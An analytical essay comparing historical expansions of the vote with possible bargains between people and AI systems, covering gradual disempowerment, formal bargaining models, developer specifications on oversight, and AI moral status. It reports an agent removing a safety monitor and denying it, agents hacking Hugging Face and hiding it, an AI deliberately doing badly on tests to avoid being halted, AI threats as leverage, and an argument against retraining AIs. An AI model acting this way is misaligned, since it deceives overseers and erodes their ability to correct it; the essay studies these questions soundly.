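The researcher Ben Garfinkel notes that states have existed for about 5,000 years, but nearly all of them were dictatorships, and democracy has been common for only about two centuries. He uses Acemoglu and Robinson's work to explain the change. Landowners feared that voters might divide up their estates. Factory owners had less to fear from voters, because a factory is harder to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Refusing reform was also riskier for factory owners, since workers lived close together in cities and a stoppage in one industry could halt several others.

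Full automation would reverse both changes. Strikes and draft resistance would no longer hurt rulers, and machines might put down protests better than police do. Most people would live on payments from the state, so the owners of the machines would have more to lose from an election. Garfinkel would bet against democracy in the long run, but warns that the theories behind the bet are very hard to confirm. Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk had made a similar prediction in *When the Robots Rise* (The National Interest, 2016), arguing that deep inequality would eventually end elites' support for democracy.

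In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) think powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect whether the organisation keeps its power. A government funded by taxes on wages benefits from schools and fair courts because they make its citizens more productive. A government funded by oil benefits much less from them, and Drago and Laine expect governments funded by taxes on AI companies to behave like oil states. In 2022 the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5 percent of its revenue from corporate taxes, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. Drago and Laine would treat a move towards the Saudi pattern as a warning.

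But oil states do not all treat their people alike. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources in the two decades after 1995, and each had a single autocrat in power from the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take this comparison from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers decide how much to spend on their people by judging the threats to their survival. If so, the loss of tax revenue from citizens need not ruin them by itself. It becomes much more dangerous for them if automated police and armies also remove those threats.

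Jan Kulveit and colleagues call the wider process gradual disempowerment. They argue that companies, governments and cultural producers replace people one job at a time because machines do the work better, and that those that keep people on fall behind. No AI system has to seize power for this to happen. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in 2025 that Western states have treated their people well because they needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Duvenaud also expects people without jobs to have far more time to protest, which could lead governments to restrict protest. That would fit the Russian case of 1864, where peasants tended to get fewer seats if there had been unrest.

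Historical support for the argument is uneven. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Von Knebel (2026) reviewed research on why democracies arose and lasted, and concluded that automated labour and rising inequality threaten them most. Von Knebel also doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason elites gave up power. According to *Extreme power concentration*, scholars still debate how much conscription contributed to democracy, and *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* questions whether the link between taxation and representation is so crucial.

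Women's suffrage fits the argument less well. Parties often gave women the vote because they expected it to help them win elections, and a party seeking votes has no reason to care whether the voters have jobs. Parties would still have this motive after automation, as long as elections decided who governed.

### Machines or the people who own them

People could lose their influence to AI systems with goals of their own, or to the few people who control obedient ones. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the second is far more likely if AI systems are aligned. People would stop earning wages, but aligned AI systems would keep no income for themselves, so all of it would go to the human owners of capital. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 percent. The essay estimates that every human losing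 power despite successful alignment is roughly a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Duvenaud is less sure that owners and presidents would stay in charge. A king can keep his throne but lose all his power to ministers who understand government better than he does, and politicians who depend on AI advisers might lose theirs in the same way. But a leader with truthful advisers could ask them whether this was happening. The essay's argument is therefore fairly strong if AI systems are truthful and obedient, but most people can take little comfort from it, since few of them own much capital.

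The two outcomes also need different remedies. Wider ownership, taxes on AI profits and protected elections could limit the power of a small group of owners. None of these measures would restrain AI systems that had stopped obeying the law, and making AI more obedient would only strengthen the owners.

### How much leverage people would need

Goldstein and others have asked whether humans and AI systems would fight. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether people would be better off than before AI even if nobody fought. The model treats humans and AI as two sides that divide a fixed stock of resources. For an AI that cares nothing about people, three quantities matter:

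- *θ*, the AI's independence, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people.
- *γ* is the cost that people could impose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the AI's full output.
- *x*<sub>h</sub> is the share of resources that people need to live as well as they did before AI.

If the AI leaves people a share *x* and they cooperate, it produces 1 − *x* of its full output. If bargaining fails, it is left with *θ* − *γ*. It will therefore never leave people more than 1 − *θ* + *γ*, and people can stay as well off as before only if

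*x*<sub>h</sub> < 1 − *θ* + *γ*.

In one of Mohseni's examples, AI makes resources in human hands three times as productive, so people need a third of the total to match their old standard of living. The model measures their well-being as 1 − *e*<sup>−3*x*</sup>, where *x* is their share of the total, so each extra unit of resources helps less than the last. In the table, their well-being before AI is set at 100, and a breakdown in bargaining is assumed to halve it.

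| AI's independence (*θ*) | Cost people can impose (*γ*) | Most the AI would leave them | Their well-being at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 123 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 20% | 71 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 40% | 111 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 71 |
| 1 | 0 | Nothing | No deal, so 50 |

An AI that could produce 80 percent of its output alone gets only 20 percent from human help, which is less than the third that people need. A credible ability to destroy another 20 percent makes up the difference. But Mohseni expects that ability to shrink relative to the AI's output. If people could destroy 20 units, they would threaten a fifth of the output of an AI producing 100 units, but only a fiftieth of the output of one producing 1,000.

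A peace that depends only on such threats is also a poor partnership, because the AI would be better off if people did not exist.

### A peaceful bargain can still be a bad one

The first row of the table shows the most that people could get, but how much they do get depends on bargaining power. They would accept anything better than the 50 they could expect from a breakdown, and about 13 percent of the resources would be worth 50 to them. So an AI that could make a final offer would offer them slightly more than 13 percent.

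Both sides would have reason to accept the deal. The AI would produce 87 percent of its full output instead of the 50 percent it could manage alone, and people would avoid a conflict, but people would live only about half as well as they did before AI existed. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would have without a deal, and a stronger side can lower the other's. An AI could do this without violence by outbidding people for land, energy and materials, which would leave them with less to fall back on.

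In one scenario Mohseni considers, AI gradually becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. People fall below their old standard of living while the AI can still produce only about a third of its output without them, because its bargaining power has grown faster than its independence. In a wider test of 16,384 combinations of assumptions, a deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 percent of cases, but the two sides reached one without alignment in only 37 percent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and aren't forecasts, but they do show that being useful to a stronger partner doesn't guarantee good terms.

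People would not all have the same leverage either. If an AI could buy what it needed from several competing groups, they would undercut one another until each got no more than it would have without a deal. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls the supply of computing. That group stays above its old standard of living until the AI is 92 percent independent, even if the AI doesn't care about the group at all. To stay above theirs, everyone else needs the AI to care about them a great deal even when it is only half independent, partly because the example gives them less bargaining power and more to lose if bargaining breaks down.

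The model can also apply if AI never becomes more than a tool. The stronger side is then made up of the people who control the AI, and the outcome for everyone else depends on how much those people care about them.

### Why people should bargain early

Shifting power can also end a bargain without causing a war. Mohseni describes a case in which people can halt the development of more capable AI after a first period of cooperation. They halt it if they expect a worse deal afterwards, even when a better-designed deal would have let both sides gain from continuing.

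In one set of calculations, when the AI did not care about people, they halted wastefully in 65 percent of the possible later situations. When the AI cared about them a good deal, the figure rose to 86 percent, because the first period had gone so well that people had more to lose. The figure fell to zero only when alignment was almost perfect.

If an AI could bind itself in advance to giving people a fair share, that would remove the reason to halt. But the two sides would also have to bargain over the terms of that commitment, and an AI that had already stopped needing people could insist on weak terms. What Sweden's Conservatives could get also depended on their bargaining strength. They won strong guarantees in 1909, while they could still block reform, but had to give up the extra votes of the rich in 1918, when they were much weaker.

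The commitment must also hold after the weaker side loses the leverage that produced it. If a stronger AI could later dismantle it, the commitment would be no more credible than the promises of money in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

People would need to know when they were losing their leverage, and an AI might have reason to hide this from them. If people planned to halt any system that became too capable, even an aligned system that wanted to keep working could gain by deliberately doing badly on tests. Mohseni therefore advises against a rule based on capability alone, and suggests tracking how much AI still depends on people for labour, chips and electricity.

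### The decline of the landed aristocracy

The AI researcher Beren Millidge uses the history of Europe's landowners to challenge some people's expectation that humans will live comfortably off their investments while AI does the work. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners owned most of the capital and ran the government, which should have put them in the best position to profit from factories and railways. Yet within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, in many countries without violence.

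Millidge argues that landowners' share of wealth fell because growth created new kinds of capital. Landowners knew what a field could yield but not which ironworks would succeed, so newcomers gained much of the new wealth. Even if owners lost only 1 percent of their share in each round of growth, they would have half of it left after 69 rounds and a tenth after about 230. Millidge thinks people might still become much richer in absolute terms, but they would lose control of the economy and eventually of the future.

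In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. The aristocracy lost its position as a class, but many of its members invested in industry and prospered, and most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Barnett thinks humans could likewise live better while holding a much smaller share of wealth and power. He considers such a peaceful decline morally acceptable if AI systems have minds that deserve freedom.

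Both versions simplify the history. Duvenaud thinks English aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms, and neither Barnett nor Millidge gives figures that would settle the question. Russian landowners lost their estates without compensation after 1917.

Lukas Finnveden, replying to Barnett, doubts that the comparison works at all. Workers and other outsiders gained on the aristocracy by earning wages, and Finnveden cannot see how wealth would have shifted to them without wages. People start out owning everything, and AI systems could not easily gain on them in the same way, because anyone can copy the systems. Some copies would work for no more than the cost of running them, which would drive down pay for the rest.

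Finnveden's point weakens both Millidge's warning and Barnett's hope, at least for people who own capital. They might stay wealthier than AI systems that never earned enough to save, although an AI with private law rights could also build wealth by trading on its own account. But people without capital would be worse off than nineteenth-century workers because, like those AI systems, they would have no wages from which to build wealth.

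### Would people still be worth employing?

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that people might keep well-paid work even if AI could do every job better. His reason is comparative advantage, the principle that a producer with limited time should concentrate on what it does best and leave other tasks to others. Suppose an hour of computing can produce drug research worth $1,000 or do bookkeeping that would take a person ten hours. A company short of computing would pay a person up to $100 an hour for the bookkeeping, because ten hours of that work would free an hour of computing for research.

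The wage depends entirely on computing being scarce. If the company could rent another hour of computing for $5, the same bookkeeping would be worth 50 cents an hour. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* predicts that computing will stay scarce, because engineers can shrink today's transistors only so much further and cheaper computing creates more demand. But data centres need land and electricity, and a shortage of either would also make it more expensive to keep people alive. Smith accepts this exception, as Mohseni notes: if energy can be turned into computing, it might even be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

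Comparative advantage also sets no minimum for wages or the number of jobs, as *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out. Horses still have uses, but *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes that there are far fewer of them than before the car. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warns that pay could fall below what people need to live, although two centuries of automation have raised average wages. In Mohseni's model, people with a comparative advantage add to AI's output, but they must add more than the share they need. In the second row of the table, they add 20 percent but need 33 percent.

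### Would people be cheap to keep?

A very rich economy might support everyone at almost no cost. If AI made resources in human hands a hundred times as productive, people in Mohseni's model could match their old standard of living with 1 percent of the total. Duvenaud agrees that supporting people might cost very little, and expects a long period in which most of them live well. The danger would come later, after the machine economy had doubled many times and some basic resource had run short. Land that could hold a data centre, for example, gets more expensive to leave to a family as the economy grows, even though manufactured goods get cheaper.

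Low cost alone gives an indifferent AI no reason to pay. It does reduce how much an AI would have to care. Mohseni measures alignment by the weight an AI puts on human well-being, from 0 to 1. For a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power, the weight must be more than

*κ* / (*κ* + *s*/*e*),

where *κ* is the AI's output per unit of resources, *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands and *e* is about 2.72. If *s* stays at 3 while *κ* reaches 100, the AI must put about 99 percent of its weight on people. If *s* rises as fast as *κ*, about 73 percent is enough. The percentages depend on how one measures the two sides' gains, but the difference between them shows why cheap provision matters.

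An AI with goals it could fully satisfy would also be easier to live with, because it would have little use for extra resources and might leave people alone. Mohseni accepts that this could be enough for people who care only about consumption. People who also want to be able to correct the AI would still need it to be somewhat aligned, since correction could interfere with even a modest goal.

Competition might gradually weaken that alignment. If aligned systems left a third of their resources to people and misaligned ones left nothing, the misaligned ones could grow faster. Even if inspectors caught half of the misaligned systems and took half of what each had, the average loss would be 25 percent. That is less than the third that aligned systems gave up, so the misaligned ones would still spread.

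### Could votes and laws outlast economic need?

Political rights can outlast the conditions that produced them. Pensioners do little paid work and governments do not need them as soldiers, but in most democracies they keep the vote and receive large transfers. Norway already had universal suffrage when it discovered oil, and it remained a democracy with a generous welfare state. Chile's old rulers kept some of the advantages their constitution gave them for a quarter of a century after losing the presidency.

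These examples are encouraging, but none of these groups faced a government that could do without nearly everyone. Pensioners live among working relatives who expect to grow old themselves, Norway still needed its workers, and the Chilean right kept its wealth and many voters. Rulers can also take rights back when they see a chance, as France's did when they restricted the vote in 1850.

The economist Robin Hanson trusts law more than shared values, and thinks people could live on income from what they own if humans and AI systems accepted the same laws. Mohseni replies that somebody must enforce those laws. Once people cannot do it themselves, they depend on another AI or on limits built into the AI, and either way they are relying on alignment. If people still control the machines, the safety of a government's opponents depends on whether the officials and soldiers who carry out orders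 can refuse to remove them. Automating those jobs would take away that protection even if every citizen kept the vote.

### What would settle the argument

Most of the dispute depends on whether AI can replace people completely. If new work for people keeps appearing, or if AI systems still need people to build robots, chips and power stations, *θ* stays below 1 and people keep some leverage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. The objection is fair because mass unemployment could cause a political reaction while voters and workers could still slow automation.

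If AI does become fully independent, its goals matter most. Mohseni's strongest conclusion is that people would need almost perfect alignment. This holds only if more resources always serve the AI's goals and the AI gains more from each extra unit of resources as it grows more capable. Without that assumption, people would not need near-perfect alignment in any of the 16,384 cases, though they would still need some in most.

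If AI obeys its owners, the outcome depends on who they are and whether anyone can still remove them from power. These questions could become urgent long before machines can do everything, because a government only has to automate its police and army to stop depending on people who might refuse orders.

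## Where does the comparison between excluded people and AI systems fail?

A government that replaced its soldiers with machines would be safe from mutiny only if the machines obeyed. Developers try to make AI systems obedient by training them. They can try to decide what a system will want, and can retrain it if the result is unsatisfactory. No ruling group in the historical cases had this option. Bismarck could ban a party or offer its voters insurance, but he could not choose what German workers wanted.

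### Choosing what the other side wants

Fearon's bargaining model and Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the franchise both take each side's preferences as fixed. Training might let the stronger side change the other's preferences and remove the conflict. In the first bargaining example, the excluded group had a 30 percent chance of winning a fight that would reduce its payoff by 0.1, so it would fight unless it got at least 0.2. If a developer trained an AI system in the same position to count any fight against people as a further loss of more than 0.2, the system would not fight even if it got nothing. The finding that a sudden threat makes concessions more likely would then not apply, because the system would pose no threat.

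Rulers have tried something similar with schools, churches and censors, but slowly and with mixed results. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that sets out how it wants its GPT models to behave. OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). No government could have redrafted the aims of its working class as often as OpenAI has revised the Spec. The version of 29 October 2026 was the eighth since May 2024, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026).

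Training does not always produce the behaviour a developer wants. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. When training fails, people may face a system whose goals nobody chose, and the theories of bargaining become relevant again.

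A developer may not know that training has failed, and asking the AI system is a poor way to find out, because training can change what a system says it wants without changing what it works towards. British MPs in 1831 could learn from petitions what reformers wanted, since the government had not trained the petitioners.

### What developers say about AI autonomy

OpenAI's October revision added a principle on human oversight that no instruction in a conversation can override. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, GPT must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and must accept that its judgement may be wrong even when it is confident. It may not hide relevant information or evade monitoring, but it should raise objections through a legitimate channel if there is one. The principle also covers people's control of future models, so GPT should not protect its successors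 from correction.

Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. The code's overriding aim is that humans keep meaningful control, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) adds that the models may not expand their own goals, and that any AI system they delegate work to must also obey shutdown instructions. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It planned to revise the draft after a public consultation and use it from 2027.

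Anthropic takes a somewhat different view in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period, because training may have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing. Claude may still object, or decline to take part in something it considers wrong. Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, but it considers irrevocable grants of high-stakes power a much larger step and wants to avoid them for now where possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character.

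None of the three companies shares authority as Meng and colleagues define it, because each could withdraw the freedom it has granted and lose little by doing so. Anthropic's aim of widening autonomy may be sincere, but Claude cannot enforce it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor distrust promises of money because they cannot enforce them either.

The companies have a good reason to avoid commitments they can't reverse, since they may need to correct a system that turns out to have dangerous goals. But the historical bargains that lasted usually included something the rulers could not easily take back, which made them credible. A similar concession to an AI system would make a mistake about that system harder to reverse.

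AI systems could gain a great deal of influence over decisions without any formal say in them. German men in 1871 were in the opposite position, with a legal vote but little authority over their government. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks its models to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not address, but it also tries to limit this discretion. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

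### Votes for systems that can copy themselves

Suppose a town has 1,000 human voters, 550 for party A and 450 for party B, and also gives a vote to an AI system that supports B. The election result depends on how the law treats copies of the system.

| Voting rule | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per system, with no copies | 550 | 451 | A |
| One vote per system, with 100 copies | 550 | 551 | B |
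| One vote shared by the system and all its copies | 550 | 451 | A |
| A tenth of all votes reserved for AI systems, which all support B | 550 | 561 | B |

If every copy gets a vote, a party's supporters can add votes by running copies of a system that favours it. The election then goes to whoever can afford the most computing. A company running 5,000 copies of an obedient system could have as many votes as the richest Swedes could cast in council elections before 1909.

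Sharing one vote among all the copies of a system removes the incentive to make more of them, but copies that work separately for years may come to want different things. Officials would also have to decide how much retraining turns a copy into a new voter. Reserving a fixed share of the vote for AI systems stops them from outvoting people, but a bloc of identical voters could still decide a close election, and rival systems could multiply to win control of that share.

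The theory that the vote is a credible commitment applies less well to AI systems, because they can be copied. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vote reassures the poor because everyone knows they will still be the majority next year. If voters can be copied, neither side knows how much power the vote transfers. People might lose their majority in an afternoon, or a developer might make a million obedient copies to outvote the AI systems that had won the vote.

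In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), the AI researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom say that a society that included digital minds might have to regulate how new ones are created, because software can reproduce so much faster than people. For similar reasons, Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce freely. Lukas Finnveden, replying to Barnett, argues that if a state paid every AI system a basic income, someone could bankrupt it by creating more systems, so the state would have to decide which ones to allow.

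In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman suggest adapting freedoms such as speech and reproduction to the unusual abilities of AI systems, much as campaign finance laws restrict what billionaires can spend on politics. Their 2021 essay also considers dividing resources between whole populations, which avoids counting individuals. For example, digital minds might receive 99.99 percent of all resources and humans 0.01 percent. If AI made the economy a million times larger, the human share would be worth 100 times today's entire economy. Both sides could do very well under this proposal, but it leaves open who would enforce the division once people were weak.

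### Abilities that keep growing

Newly enfranchised workers could form parties and unions, but each worker remained about as capable as before. Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct, by contrast, predicts that superintelligent systems will outperform people at most tasks within the next decade, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026).

If AI systems' abilities keep growing quickly, experience will be a less reliable basis for trust than it was in South Africa. White South Africans could learn a good deal about how the ANC would govern later from its conduct during the guaranteed coalition. If an AI system's abilities doubled every year, after five years it would be 32 times as capable as when it made the bargain. Its good behaviour while it could not win a fight would be weak evidence of what it would do once it could. The case for temporary guarantees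 would be stronger if progress levelled off, or if people could slow it.

Human lifespans also limited how long many guarantees lasted. Pinochet's personal protection, for example, ended when he died. An AI system does not age, so property or office granted to it for life might never pass to anyone else. A developer could also retire a system within a year, leaving nobody to receive what the developer had promised it.

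AI systems may also find it easier to act together. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor can threaten a revolt only occasionally, partly because organising one is hard. Copies of the same model start with the same goals and can exchange messages almost instantly. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and at times tried to hide what they had done. The incident shows that large numbers of agents can already coordinate, although it was not a revolt.

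If AI systems could threaten people at any time, Acemoglu and Robinson's model would predict that people would give the systems payments rather than votes. But the model assumes that the threat does not grow from year to year, which is doubtful for AI.

### Would excluding AI systems be unjust?

Poor people and women had interests that mattered morally even when rulers denied it, so we can count their inclusion as a gain whatever the rulers' motives. A lasting bargain with AI systems is harder to judge because we don't know whether they have experiences or interests that matter. If they don't, people might give up resources and gain only safety. If they do, a peaceful arrangement might hide an injustice to billions of copies.

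Barnett argues that what a mind is made of should not decide whether it deserves freedom. We let children grow up, gain legal rights and become powerful, so we need a reason to treat an equally sophisticated AI system differently. He thinks advanced systems may well be conscious, because consciousness is widespread among animals and probably serves some function, and machines that behave similarly might need it too. He also leans towards thinking that a being with meaningful preferences has moral worth even if it does not feel pleasure and pain as humans do.

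In Barnett's main thought experiment, parents genetically engineer a child to serve them, and they rewrite the child's mind if it develops a harmless wish of its own, such as collecting paperclips. Most people would be horrified. Barnett sees little moral difference between this and retraining an advanced AI system merely because it has goals that do not serve people.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, takes the opposite view. In the essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he argues that there is no evidence that current systems are conscious, but that they will soon seem to be. He warns that people may then campaign for AI rights and citizenship, which would create new social divisions and complicate existing struggles for rights. He wants developers not to build systems that appear conscious. According to BNN Bloomberg, Microsoft calls its AI "not conscious"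 in a draft code and states, "We reject the pursuit of legal personhood". Anthropic says in its constitution that it is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude can have moral status.

Barnett's principle is persuasive for two minds that differ only in what they are made of, but it does not show that present or future AI systems have such minds. Animals share an evolutionary history and much of their nervous system with us, while a language model trained on human writing would learn to describe feelings whether or not it had any. But Suleyman cannot be certain that AI systems lack consciousness, because scientists have no agreed test for it. Microsoft also profits from the work of these systems and would owe them nothing if he is right, and ruling groups have often been confident that the people whose labour they used were inferior. His warning about social divisions could be right even if he is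 wrong about consciousness.

A developer can also train a model to say that it is conscious, not conscious or unsure, so its answer is very weak evidence either way. When people who demanded the vote described their own interests, their rulers had much better reason to believe them.

If AI systems have moral status, training them to want nothing for themselves might be exploitation rather than a fair route to peace. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent may not protect an AI system if someone engineered that consent, or if one very compliant system copies itself into a huge exploited workforce. A defender of such training could reply that nobody chooses their first preferences, and that a system that wants to help loses nothing by helping. This reply is reasonable for a system that has never wanted anything else, but much weaker for one whose developer erased its earlier goals.

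Barnett would extend freedoms to AI systems gradually and restrict any that prove dangerous, because people have long experience of how children turn out and almost none of how advanced AI systems will behave. He disagrees most with Suleyman about the long run, when he thinks sufficiently capable systems should have the same kind of legal independence as human adults.

### Promises that people could not make

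Some differences make peace easier. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not prove its strength to Russia without revealing its plan of attack. Clifton's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests how AI systems might avoid this problem. It discusses artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which could do most of what human minds can do.

Two AGIs could make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report back only what the two sides needed to reach a bargain. For example, one system could prove, without revealing its methods, that it had a 70 percent chance of winning a fight. The two could then hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the damage of fighting. To make sure the loser accepted the result, they could build a successor whose only goal was to carry out the agreement.

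These methods would deal with both of Fearon's causes of war, hidden information and unenforceable promises. Clifton gives several reasons for doubt:

- A system that spent time building a more transparent successor might fall behind its rivals.
- Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could inspect each other or redesign themselves.
- Some systems might be too complex for anyone to verify what they would do.
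- Two systems might commit themselves to incompatible demands before they knew what the other had done.

In the last case, if each system had committed itself to taking at least 60 percent of what was at stake, their ability to keep promises would guarantee a fight. They could reduce this danger by agreeing to bargain again whenever their first commitments clashed. But partial improvements in credibility could still make matters worse, because a system that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat.

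Clifton mainly considers conflict between AI systems. In a bargain with people, one side would have most of the new abilities. People might learn to inspect a system's goals, but the system could not inspect a government's intentions in the same way. Nor can a parliament build a successor that is certain to honour its treaties. AI systems might therefore become more trustworthy to people without people becoming more trustworthy to them. That would still help by giving people less reason to strike first.

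Developers might also give AI systems goals that make conflict less likely or less harmful. OpenAI's principle of accepting correction is one attempt. The new Model Spec also tells GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real even in what looks like a test, so that tests measure how it behaves elsewhere. If models reliably followed this rule, people could judge them more easily.

Clifton also discusses surrogate goals, which might lead an AI system to respond to a harmless threat, such as a threat to simulate clouds, as it would to a threat against something its overseer values. An opponent could then make the harmless threat and get the same response, and little would be lost if the opponent carried it out.

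Training can also make a system more prone to conflict. If developers reward a system for beating its opponent by the widest margin, it gains by giving up 1 point to make the opponent lose 3. Clifton recommends finding and removing training conditions that reward this. Historical rulers had no comparable way to make either side less willing to fight.

### Why a threat does not justify a concession

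The British evidence suggests that riots made voters more likely to support reform in 1831. But the riots did not strengthen the farm labourers' claim to a vote, and the frightened voters did not grant it anyway. Many historical samples also include only transitions that happened, so they are little help in estimating how often threats fail.

Rewarding threats from AI systems could produce more threats. Suppose a system loses 1 when people refuse its demand and gains 10 when they give in. It gains on average from making threats if people give in more than one time in eleven. Successful rebels in the past encouraged others elsewhere, but each new group still had to organise. A successful method could spread through every copy of an AI system, and an account of it might enter the training data of later ones.

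People may still give in to an AI system's threat if resisting would be disastrous, just as a government may pay a ransom to save hostages. Giving in would not show that the system deserved what it demanded, or that people should make the same choice next time.

People can also refuse to reward threats and still give AI systems protections or more autonomy for other reasons. Salib and Goldstein want people to offer private law rights while AI systems are still weak, before a threat could force the decision. Anthropic makes wider autonomy conditional on trust. A developer could make such a policy more credible by publishing in advance what evidence would lead it to grant more freedom, and by letting outsiders judge whether a system had met the standard. It could also show that objections raised through legitimate channels sometimes change its decisions, so that a system with a good case would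 have less to gain from a threat.
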